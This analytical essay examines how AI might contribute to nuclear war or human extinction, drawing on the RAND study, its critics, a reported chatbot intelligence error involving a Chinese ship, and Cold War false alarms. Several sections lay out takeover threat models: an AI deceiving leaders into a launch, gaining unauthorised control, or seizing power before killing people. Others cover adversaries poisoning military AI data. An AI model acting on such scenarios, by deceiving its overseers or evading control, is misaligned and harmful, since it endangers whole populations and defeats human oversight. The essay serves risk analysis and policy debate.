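The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three routes to nuclear war that a RAND study considered. A government might deliberately build AI into its nuclear decisions. An AI might gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems, probably through computer networks. Or disinformation from an AI might lead people to use the weapons. RAND divides this disinformation into "soft" and "hard". Soft disinformation is messaging about adversaries and political systems that convinces leaders they need to strike, such as a false report to a president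 about a rival's intentions. Hard disinformation is manipulated technical data or signals, such as invented missiles on officers' screens.

The finding on extinction does not depend on how the AI would start a nuclear war. Vermeer assumes the AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, and says some people would most likely survive even then. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the strikes would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. According to a passage quoted in The Sociable, the team "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

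Other researchers rate the effects of nuclear war as worse. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a *Lancet* study that counts nuclear war among the threats of extinction this century, though it rates the likelihood as low.

RAND's hypothesis held up less well for the other two dangers, disease and greenhouse gases. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, so an AI would have to find and kill the surviving isolated communities. The team could not rule this out. It also found that a few hundred megatons of certain powerful greenhouse gases could make the earth uninhabitable. It called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it said it was unclear how AI would bring this about. Vermeer concludes that it is "not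 absurd" to say AI could kill everyone. The search for mechanisms made sceptics take two of the dangers more seriously, which is a reason to ask for mechanisms.

### What the study leaves open about nuclear war

RAND tested whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it could start a nuclear war. Vermeer says a nuclear war started by an AI would be "cataclysmic", but even a war that killed most of humanity would not have disproved his hypothesis.

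An AI would also need much less to cause a single launch by deception than to cause extinction. The study concludes that an AI could cause extinction only if it had all of four things: the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to keep running without people, and the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing. To cause a launch, its objective could be anything a launch would serve. It would not need to control any missiles, because people would fire them, and it might not need to survive the war unless its goal required that. The only ability on the list that it would always need is the ability to deceive people. The study's requirements are therefore much less reassuring about nuclear use than about extinction.

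The study did reach a narrower conclusion about nuclear use. According to the Los Angeles Times, RAND judged that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command and control has strict safeguards. It said this could change if governments put AI into the chain of decisions or if an AI gained unauthorised access. Those conditions fit an AI that sends false data through military systems, but they fit less well when a president believes a forged report and gives a lawful order, because that involves no unauthorised access.

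### The reply to RAND, and the request for one counterexample

The Existential Risk Observatory mainly objects that three analysts tried to predict what something much more intelligent than themselves would do. The analysts studied three ways of killing everyone but gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to those. The objection applies the reasoning of the chess comparison to a specific study.

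A failed search should reassure people more when the searchers had a better chance of succeeding. Let *d* be the chance that analysts would find a workable route if one existed, and suppose they never mistake a bad route for a good one. When they find nothing, the odds that a route exists fall to (1 − *d*) times what they were. An initial probability of 50 percent would drop to about 9 percent if *d* were 0.9, but only to about 47 percent if *d* were 0.1. The Observatory's position implies that *d* is low whenever the planner is more capable than the analysts.

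This reply is more convincing for some parts of the study than for others. It is a weak objection to RAND's claim that nuclear weapons alone would leave survivors, because that claim rests mainly on physical limits, such as the number of warheads and the area of farmland, which do not depend on the planner's intelligence. The reply is strongest on what a president could be brought to believe, because there is no known physical limit on persuasion, and three researchers could easily miss a deception that would work. That question matters most for a nuclear launch, but RAND did not need to answer it to reach its finding on extinction.

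The Observatory also argues that an AI could take control first and kill people later, or never. It points to the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. An AI might likewise show enough strength to make people give in, or manipulate the media until they no longer resisted, and after that it would have unlimited time. But the German army already had aircraft and troops, and everyone knew it. The comparison shows that conquest can take few deaths, but it doesn't explain how an AI would get that kind of power.

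One commenter under the reply wrote that the Observatory "could have done with a concrete example". Another accepted that people cannot reason as a superhuman mind would, but argued that an AI would still have only a limited set of tools, and that the natural first step was to describe one strategy RAND had missed. The answer they got was that whoever controls a population can order some of its members to kill the rest. That is true, and history has examples, but it only covers what an AI could do after it had won control.

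The request for a counterexample is fair because RAND stated its hypothesis in a form that one example could overturn. The example would only have to show each stage and give a reason to think the AI could pass it, even if the AI's actual plan were different. RAND's own study already contains part of such an example for nuclear use. The Observatory reads the study as treating two of its nuclear routes, deception of the people with authority over the weapons and unauthorised control, as serious risks that fall short of extinction only because a single nuclear winter probably would not cause it. Soft and hard disinformation outline a mechanism that starts with a false belief and ends with a launch, but they lack evidence on whether an AI would attempt the deception, whether the people checking the false report would believe it, and whether anyone would fire because of it.

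## The case that ordinary AI error, not a deceiving AI, is the danger

People who hold the third view think the argument about deceiving AI overlooks a danger that people can already describe and that does not require an AI with its own goals or superhuman skill. Officials use AI systems to collect, sort and summarise information. Some of what those systems produce is false, or true but easy to misread, and people in a crisis may act on it before anyone checks it.

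Ordinary error looks like an easier route to nuclear war than deception, which would have to pass four stages. An error doesn't require the AI to have a goal that a launch would serve, so the frequency of serious errors matters instead. The AI also doesn't need to gain access, because staff have already given it. The false belief must still survive checking, and someone with authority must still act on it.

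### Human blind spots, speed and overload

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could bring about a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge. Slovic is a psychologist who studies risk and Lin is a specialist in security policy, and their article appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026. Their argument starts with weaknesses in human judgement. Feelings don't keep pace with the number of people who suffer, so a million deaths can register as little more than a statistic, an effect known as psychic numbing. Attention is also limited, so in a crisis, saving troops or stopping an attack can crowd out larger consequences that are harder to picture, such as ruined harvests and worldwide starvation.

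One of their experiments illustrates the numbing. Nearly 3,000 American adults read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could support fighting on, or a nuclear strike on a major city that would end the war sooner with no further American troop deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6 percent of participants who read that it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and by 27.6 percent of those who read that it would kill 2 million. A twentyfold increase in deaths reduced support by only four percentage points. When participants later saw the two strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 percent, apparently because the smaller strike looked more acceptable next to the larger one.

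The experiment gave explicit casualty figures, and nobody was misled about them. Slovic and Lin conclude that making AI more accurate would not be enough, because leaders can badly misjudge accurate information. They want institutions that protect leaders from their worst impulses.

The experiment is good evidence that people weigh mass death poorly and that the options they are given affect their decisions. It is weaker evidence about presidents, who would have advisers and would have to live with the result. It also didn't test AI, so the claim that AI makes these weaknesses worse is an inference. The inference is reasonable because an AI that drafted a leader's list of options would influence which comparisons the leader made.

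According to Slovic and Lin, AI adds to the pressure because warnings, images and reports can now arrive faster than people can digest them. In their example, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official wonders what the enemy is preparing. Since the AI is right, the danger they describe includes more than AI error.

There is some evidence that AI speeds up military decisions. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) quotes an American officer at an exercise in Morocco who said that a decision had taken three minutes when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. That decision was about an artillery strike, and a person approved the target. But an officer with three minutes has less time to notice that something is wrong, and nuclear warnings already leave very little time.

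### Why governments would keep the launch decision

Much public worry concerns a different danger, that governments will let an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers, that this is very unlikely. He mentions a widely reported King's College London study in which language models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. He thinks such studies assume that a leader would either hand the decision to an AI or ask its advice at the critical moment, and he expects leaders to do neither.

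Some of his reasons are technical and legal. Governments could not trust an AI with the decision unless enemies could not manipulate its inputs, which engineers have found very hard to ensure. There are also no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. An American defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Singer accepts that technology may improve and laws can change, so he relies more on politics. National leaders are usually confident in their own judgement, and authoritarian leaders are especially unwilling to give power away. In China, the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party.

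He adds that armed forces have little use for AI in this role. They want it for finding and hitting moving targets, whereas nuclear targets are large and planners usually choose them in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for using AI in nuclear decisions.

This is a convincing argument about handing over the decision, but it applies less to influence. Singer thinks leaders would not blindly follow an AI against their own judgement. But that judgement depends on what they believe, and an AI may have helped form those beliefs hours earlier, in a summary that nobody thought of as advice. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that AI is increasingly used in systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch and identify what an attacker could disable beforehand, work the military calls "left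 of launch". An error there could lead a government to attack an enemy's nuclear forces before any missile had been launched, even though people made every decision.

Rules about such uses also seem incomplete. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, as Futurism reports, that his organisation could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. Such guidance may still exist without being public, since much of this subject is secret.

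### Arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed

Singer thinks AI is already making it more likely that people will start a nuclear war, and he gives three mechanisms.

The first is an arms race. In earlier races, a country that was behind could still defend itself. Germany launched 17 capital ships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29, yet the German navy fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. Many leaders think AI is different, because a country that falls behind might never catch up. Each advance by one side therefore makes the other feel less secure. This could make war of any kind more likely, but a critic could fairly object that Singer doesn't trace the steps from the race to a nuclear launch.

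Miscalculation comes closer to supporting the critics' case. AI systems invent facts, and those trained on past wars may have learned the wrong lessons for the next one. People may also use AI to deceive their enemies or the public, and leaders may misunderstand the technology. Before the First World War, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. That belief helped hurry governments into a war in which those technologies favoured the defender. Singer sees a similar belief about AI today. He adds that governments can count a rival's ships and warheads but can't easily measure how well its AI would fight. Of these problems, only the invented facts and other false outputs are AI errors. The rest come from people using AI to deceive or being overconfident about it.

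"Machine speed" refers mainly to new weapons. Boost-glide missiles manoeuvre in flight, and Singer says AI-enabled guidance helps them avoid sensors, so defenders detect them later. He estimates that leaders could have less than ten minutes to check whether an attack is real and choose a response, down from 15–30. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, advisers proposed some of the most dangerous options in the first few days, but there was time to reject them. Singer would therefore prioritise arms control for these missiles over bans on AI launching weapons.

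AI didn't create the time pressure on leaders. They would already have only minutes to decide how to respond to an ordinary missile attack, and new missiles would leave them even less time.

Rethink Priorities lists another route to nuclear war that needs no intent, in which an incident involving conventionally armed autonomous weapons escalates. As with Singer's mechanisms, the early steps are easier to describe than the later ones.

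### The Chinese ship

A case from the spring of 2026 suggests that the early steps can happen. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes how, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

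Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays an account of the error from CNN's sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which US Special Operations Command Pacific had supplied. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, which military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, and sent it out.

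Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* cites four sources who said forces began preparing to intercept the ship, and two who described armed personnel getting ready to board. Military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then stopped. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

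All of this comes from people CNN did not name. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to its questions. Engadget also asked the Defense Department for comment and had received no answer when it published *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed or denied the story since.

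Reports also differ about who made the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the false identification to the analyst, while most other accounts attribute it to the chatbot. If the chatbot gave a cautious answer and the analyst overstated it, the incident would be partly a human error. Nobody outside the government can check whether that happened without seeing the exchange.

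The claim about war is the least certain part. Boarding a Chinese ship by force could have led to shooting, but China might instead have protested and demanded an apology. No published evidence shows which was more likely.

### What follows if the sources are right

If CNN's sources are right, a false statement from a chatbot set off preparations for an armed operation against another nuclear power. The incident is much better evidence than a hypothetical scenario, because officials believed the statement and acted on it.

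The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because once the chatbot's answer was in the standard format, readers had no obvious sign of where it came from. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a similar danger with an invented example. One AI summarises a fictional missile strike from a military exercise, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend an urgent response. The "exercise" label disappears along the way. An officer then sees three documents that seem to confirm each other, although all three come from the same fictional event.

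Whether reports are independent can greatly change how likely an attack seems. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an officer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is under way, and that a report of one is ten times as likely if the attack is real as if it isn't. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 1,000 and raise the chance to about 50 percent, while three versions of one report would multiply the odds by only 10 and raise it to about 1 percent. An officer who couldn't tell the two cases apart might order forces to prepare for war because of a single mistake.

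The ship incident does not show how much AI contributed to the risk. Analysts made serious mistakes long before chatbots, and Singer mentions the George W. Bush administration's claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. Showing that AI had made matters worse would require comparing how often reports are wrong, and how often checkers catch the errors, with and without it. No such comparison is public, but there are reasons to expect that one would be unfavourable to AI. 444's *Az amerikai hadsereg majdnem háborúba keveredett Kínával* (2026), a Hungarian summary of CNN's report, says that some veteran intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, think it pressures analysts to work faster and so makes mistakes more likely. According to Hindustan Times, officials also said the government has no single standard for checking what its various AI tools produce.

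Others would mostly blame inadequate checking. The Decoder reports that the US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note saying one of them was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who helped bring AI into the Pentagon, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, so that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If he is right, AI is giving the military more reports to check after it has lost many of the people who could check them.

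Checking did stop the operation against the ship. A sceptic can reasonably count that in favour of existing safeguards, as with the Cold War false alarms that people caught in time. The strength of that evidence depends on why officials took a second look. If every operation of this kind gets a final review, the system worked, though later than it should have. If officials looked again only because someone happened to have doubts, the next false report might get through. The published accounts don't give the reason.

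The incident was also far from nuclear use. Before anyone fired a nuclear weapon, the boarding would have had to go ahead, China to respond with force, the fighting to spread, and a leader to choose nuclear weapons over every other option. Whether the incident counts as a near-miss depends on whether it raised the chance of nuclear use at all, which is debatable.

Sam Biddle, a journalist at The Intercept, draws a much stronger conclusion in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). He contrasts the case with the fears of AI researchers who say their technology could kill everyone, calling their account of how this would happen "vague" and the details of their scenarios "fuzzy". Some imagine an AI helping to create a new biological weapon, and others imagine thousands of AI agents attacking vital infrastructure at once. Meanwhile, he writes, a language model under direct human supervision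 almost misled the United States into starting a war with China, which could have led to human extinction.

Biddle is right that the ship incident has a clearer mechanism than those scenarios, at least up to the point where officials stopped the operation. After that point, his account has the weakness he criticises in others. He would need to explain how a boarding becomes a war, how the war becomes nuclear, and how a nuclear war kills everyone. RAND's analysts thought a nuclear war most likely would not kill everyone. The incident supports concern about AI in military intelligence, but it does not show that extinction was close or that other fears about AI are imaginary.

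### Misleading the same system on purpose

People who worry about deception can also cite the ship incident. If officials will act on an AI's unintended false statement, they might also act on a deliberate one.

Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains how this could work. Military AI systems are generally more useful when they draw on more data, so armed forces have a reason to add commercial and public sources to their own intelligence, but each added source could also bring in false information. A hostile intelligence service could plant forged documents or synthetic images where the system will find them. It might intend only to make the system choose the wrong targets, but cause an escalation that nobody wanted. The chatbot in the ship incident drew on open sources as well as secret ones. If someone had planted false records about the ship in the open sources, those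 records might have led it to the same conclusion.

Erin Dumbacher treats error and forgery as parts of one problem in a Foreign Affairs analysis, which Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* summarises in Bulgarian. A deepfake (a convincing fake video, image or recording) might persuade a nuclear power's leader that an enemy was about to strike first. An AI-based intelligence system might also raise a false alarm about an enemy's mobilisation without any forgery. She wants people to keep control of early warning in either case.

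AI errors could be numerous enough that some would get past even careful checking. If analysts wrote 100,000 reports a year with AI, one in 1,000 contained a serious false claim, and checkers caught 99 percent of those, about one would still get through every year. (These figures are also invented.) But errors are not aimed at anything, so most would concern something unimportant or come at a quiet time, whereas a deceiver could pick the subject and the moment.

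A deceiver could also prepare for officials to double-check a report. When officials examined the ship report, nobody was trying to hide the mistake in it. If someone had forged supporting evidence, a closer look might have made the report seem more convincing.

The ship incident makes it more believable that false information can reach the people who matter and survive the first checks. It is not evidence that an AI would create such information to serve a goal of its own, because the deceivers in these examples are people.

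Some defences work against both accidental and deliberate falsehoods. Either kind is easier to check when a report clearly states which parts came from an AI, and from what sources. Better accuracy is less certain to help. A chatbot that rarely made mistakes would cause fewer incidents like the one with the Chinese ship, but analysts might check it less often, which would help anyone who learned how to mislead it.

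## What happened in the best-documented false alarms and misunderstandings

People who argue from near-misses, whether to raise alarm or to reassure, rely mostly on the same few cases. Declassified documents and interviews now make it fairly clear what started and ended most of them, but how close any of them came to nuclear use is much harder to establish. Later evidence has complicated the popular accounts of three cases: the submarine B-59, Stanislav Petrov's alarm and the Able Archer exercise.

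### The submarine B-59, October 1962

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the US Navy hunted four Soviet diesel submarines near Cuba without knowing that each carried a nuclear torpedo. American ships dropped small, harmless explosive charges to signal submerged submarines to surface. The US government had described this signal to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but according to the National Security Archive (2012), the submarine commanders later said they never received the message. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the sailors below.

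On 27 October the submarine B-59 was running out of battery power and could not reach Moscow by radio. The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, and appears in the journalist Mozgovoi's book *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002). Orlov said the captain, Valentin Savitsky, became furious and ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then consulted Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and Ivan Maslennikov, a political officer, and decided to surface instead.

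In accounts collected by the National Security Archive (2022), other Soviet submariners describe a second scare after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights on and fired past it. Savitsky, dazzled, thought the war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still at the top, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, and called Savitsky back.

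Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Peace News, a campaign magazine, summarises a different version from the historian Serhii Plokhy, in which the crew closed the torpedo tube doors after the Americans apologised by signal lamp. That would mean preparations had already started.

The evidence that Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky is fairly good, but the evidence that he formally vetoed a nuclear launch, as popular accounts claim, is weaker. Peace News says that Savitsky needed the consent of both Arkhipov and Maslennikov. The National Security Archive's documents mention oral instructions that told captains to use the torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine. But a security officer on another of the submarines said that arming the torpedo required permission from headquarters.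 The officers may not all have understood the rules the same way.

Arkhipov spoke about the incident in public only once, in 1997, and did not claim to have stopped anything. He said that within a couple of minutes "it became clear" that the plane was firing alongside the submarine rather than at it. But he had a reason to play the incident down, because he resented the publication of Orlov's story, which he thought defamed the Soviet military. None of the others who described the scene on the conning tower had witnessed it. Savitsky might have calmed down without Arkhipov, or he might have fired.

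Savitsky's false belief seems to have lasted only minutes, and nobody above the submarine brigade knew of it at the time. It was still dangerous, because the weapon was on board and the people who could have corrected him could not be reached. The checks on a president's decision would have made no difference.

### The exercise data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens in the United States showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the alarm began shortly before 9 a.m. and that senior officers at three command posts immediately held a conference to assess the threat. Crews in the underground control centres for American missiles received a preliminary warning of a massive attack. The system also sent the warning automatically to command centres in Canada and Britain, according to a memorandum to President Carter.

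Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects news reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the fault.

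The false attack in the 1979 alarm would have looked realistic because people had designed the simulation to resemble a real one. This makes it the closest of the six cases to what a skilled forger might produce. But the simulation imitated only the computers' output. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, American radar sites reported no missiles, and some officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. Another account by the organisation says the alarm lasted six minutes, until satellite data failed to confirm it.

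According to a famous story, the warning almost reached President Carter. Robert Gates, who later became director of the CIA, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at three in the morning from his military assistant, William Odom, who said that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no attack.

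Gates placed the call in November 1979, but a call at three in the morning doesn't fit an alarm that began around nine. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, when a different fault produced false numbers. Odom's notes, released in 2020, raise doubts about whether the call happened as Brzezinski remembered it. So the claim that a false alarm came within a minute of reaching the president rests on a story whose date and details are uncertain.

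### The failed chip of June 1980

NORAD's computers regularly sent messages to other command centres stating how many missiles they had detected, and the number was normally "000". In the early hours of 3 June 1980, some of the zeros changed to twos, so the messages reported first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific also took off, and nobody has publicly explained why.

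Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing unusual, so they called off further action. The same error occurred again on 6 June. According to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, staff contained the error before it led to another threat conference, although some bomber crews again started their engines.

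The Pentagon blamed a faulty 46-cent computer chip, but Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests. Brown expected other false alerts. But because he trusted the people who read the data, he said in a memo reproduced by Time that there was "no chance" that anyone would take irretrievable action over ambiguous computer information.

Both American alarms support part of his argument, since staff compared the computers' output with the sensors and quickly found the error. But his assurance covered only the American side. Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert level. An unnamed official could only say he hoped the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained privately to Carter about the 1979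 alarm, saying there should be no errors in such matters.

### Petrov's alarm, 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the Soviet Union's new satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles, eventually five (Forden, Podvig and Postol, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The satellites had actually detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov decided that the alarm was false and told his superiors so.

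The system sent alarms of this kind up the chain of command automatically, and Petrov told his superiors not to believe this one. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* wrongly says that he did not inform them, and that this prevented a panicked retaliation. The historian Miles says in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the General Staff accepted Petrov's conclusion straight away. Nobody with the power to order a launch is known to have believed the warning, even briefly.

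People dispute what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that a different officer might have misjudged the warning and that a Soviet strike "might well" have followed. Petrov told the BBC that if he had confirmed the attack, "nobody would have said a word against it", according to Arab News.

There are good reasons to doubt that war would have followed. Three more command centres would have assessed the alarm before any decision: those of the early-warning forces, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. They would have had satellite data but no confirmation from radar. Soviet forces were also organised mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, although the military was working on ways to respond sooner. A warning alone would most likely have led to a preliminary command readying the forces to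 fire, with any launch delayed until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

This makes Petrov's decision less decisive than in the popular story, but it still mattered. A preliminary command would have been dangerous in itself during such a tense year, especially if American intelligence had noticed it. The reassuring argument also depends on frightened leaders following their plans.

Miles also takes the General Staff's quick agreement as evidence that Soviet commanders did not really expect an American attack that autumn. If they had, he argues, they would have challenged an officer who dismissed a warning of one. This is reasonable evidence, but a single exchange can't show much about their general state of mind. They may have trusted the duty officer more than a satellite system that was about a year old.

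### Able Archer, November 1983

Six weeks later, NATO held Able Archer 83, one of its annual exercises, in which its command posts rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. An exercise can hide a real attack, and the Soviet Union had used one in 1968 to bring troops into Czechoslovakia. In the popular account, Soviet leaders feared that Able Archer was hiding an attack and prepared to strike first.

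That account depends heavily on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that Moscow sent a telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Miles says no such telegram has turned up in the archives, and that later writers have mostly repeated Gordievsky. KGB stations abroad also had to report alarming information even when their officers doubted it, so a frightening message didn't necessarily mean that anyone believed it.

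Miles looked instead at records from the Soviet Union's allies. East German officers had described the exercise's scenario in advance, including its nuclear phase, and noted that it did not reflect NATO's view of the actual situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Soviet forces raised their alert in some places, but the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise reached its nuclear phase. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's top committee, discussed only domestic matters at its next meeting, though it had held an emergency session that September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

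The National Security Archive (2018) disagrees with Miles's reading of the period and has published Soviet documents to support its view. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later the Soviet leader, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Days after Able Archer, Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real deployments. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces at the time, recalled that his unit went on combat alert and that the chief of the General Staff followed the exercise constantly.

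Both sides cite some of the same evidence. Miles quotes Yesin saying that Soviet commanders knew NATO was holding an exercise and not planning a nuclear attack. Both sides also cite a 1981 conversation in which Andropov said that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. Miles takes this as a sign of confidence, but in the National Security Archive's longer quotation, Andropov adds, "Maybe I am wrong."

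These statements fit together if Soviet leaders worried about an attack in general, thought this exercise was probably harmless, and took precautions in case it wasn't. Ustinov's warning is weaker evidence of private fear, because he published it in *Pravda* while Moscow was campaigning against new American missiles in Europe. The National Security Archive itself says there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. But much of the Soviet record remains closed, and the archives of allied governments can't fully show what a sick and secretive leader thought.

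American restraint may have helped as well. President Reagan and other senior figures stayed out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal. Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. He came to believe that the world had narrowly avoided war, but American intelligence agencies did not agree.

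### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine, possibly the first shot of an attack meant to blind their radars. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. He reportedly consulted his defence minister and senior officers. Within minutes, further radar tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

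This is the only one of the six cases in which a country's leader reportedly dealt with the alarm while it was happening. It is also among the worst documented, since much of the evidence comes from Yeltsin and other Russian officials rather than from released records. Some analysts doubt that he came close to deciding to fire. A single rocket at a time of good relations with Washington gave him little reason to do so.

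### Cases of deliberate deception

None of these six cases involved deliberate deception. The American ships around B-59 were trying to communicate with it, the computer and satellite errors were accidents, NATO was running an exercise, and Norway had announced its rocket launch. In other documented Cold War cases, governments did send false or misleading signals on purpose, but those cases only partly match the fear about AI.

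The closest example among the events of 1983 is a series of American naval operations. According to a declassified history that the National Security Archive cites, US warships sailed close to Soviet waters and sent aircraft that flew towards Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. The history says that these actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". In the spring of 1983, navy aircraft also made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on a small Pacific island. Andropov responded with an order to shoot at any aircraft that crossed into Soviet territory.

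On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told an East German colleague that the Soviet Union would not have fired if it had known the plane was carrying passengers. The American feints plausibly made this mistake more likely by making Soviet air defences more suspicious, but that is an inference. If it is correct, a deliberate false signal contributed, months later, to a mistake that nobody intended.

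In October 1969, Richard Nixon ordered a secret alert of American nuclear forces to make Soviet leaders think he might drastically escalate the Vietnam War. There is little sign that it changed their policy. In 1962, Soviet officials had used deception to reassure instead, telling Kennedy's government that the weapons going to Cuba were defensive. The Americans felt safer because they believed this, and the crisis began when they discovered the truth.

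Governments have tried to mislead each other about nuclear forces and possible attacks, sometimes successfully. But none of these governments wanted a nuclear launch. They wanted to win concessions, make the other side more cautious or keep secrets, and a war would have hurt them badly. Unlike some possible AIs, they therefore had reasons to limit the deception.

### Luck or working safeguards

Historians and political scientists disagree about why none of these events led to nuclear use. Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, treats the American false alarms as "normal accidents", failures that complex systems can be expected to produce. He thinks the 1979 and 1980 alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. In his view, officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless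 individual rather than the design of the warning system.

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, argues that luck played a part in some nuclear crises, and that people become overconfident when they treat a good outcome as proof that someone was in control. Bruno Tertrais, a French defence analyst, examined the record of supposed close calls and argues instead that the world did not come close to nuclear war, because leaders were cautious and safeguards worked.

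The chip failure of June 1980 fits Tertrais's view best, since officers compared the computers with the sensors, as they were supposed to, and the answer was clear. B-59 is the best case for luck, because a signals officer happened to be in the stairway at the right moment and Arkhipov to be on that submarine rather than one of the other three.

Petrov's alarm is harder to classify as either luck or a working safeguard. The Soviet military had put an officer in the bunker to judge the computers' reports, so his doubt was arguably part of the safeguard. But if another officer in his place would have confirmed the attack, the outcome also depended on who was on duty. It depended less on that the more people above Petrov in the chain of command would have questioned the alarm. Sagan and Tertrais could agree on every fact about that night and still disagree about how reassuring it is.

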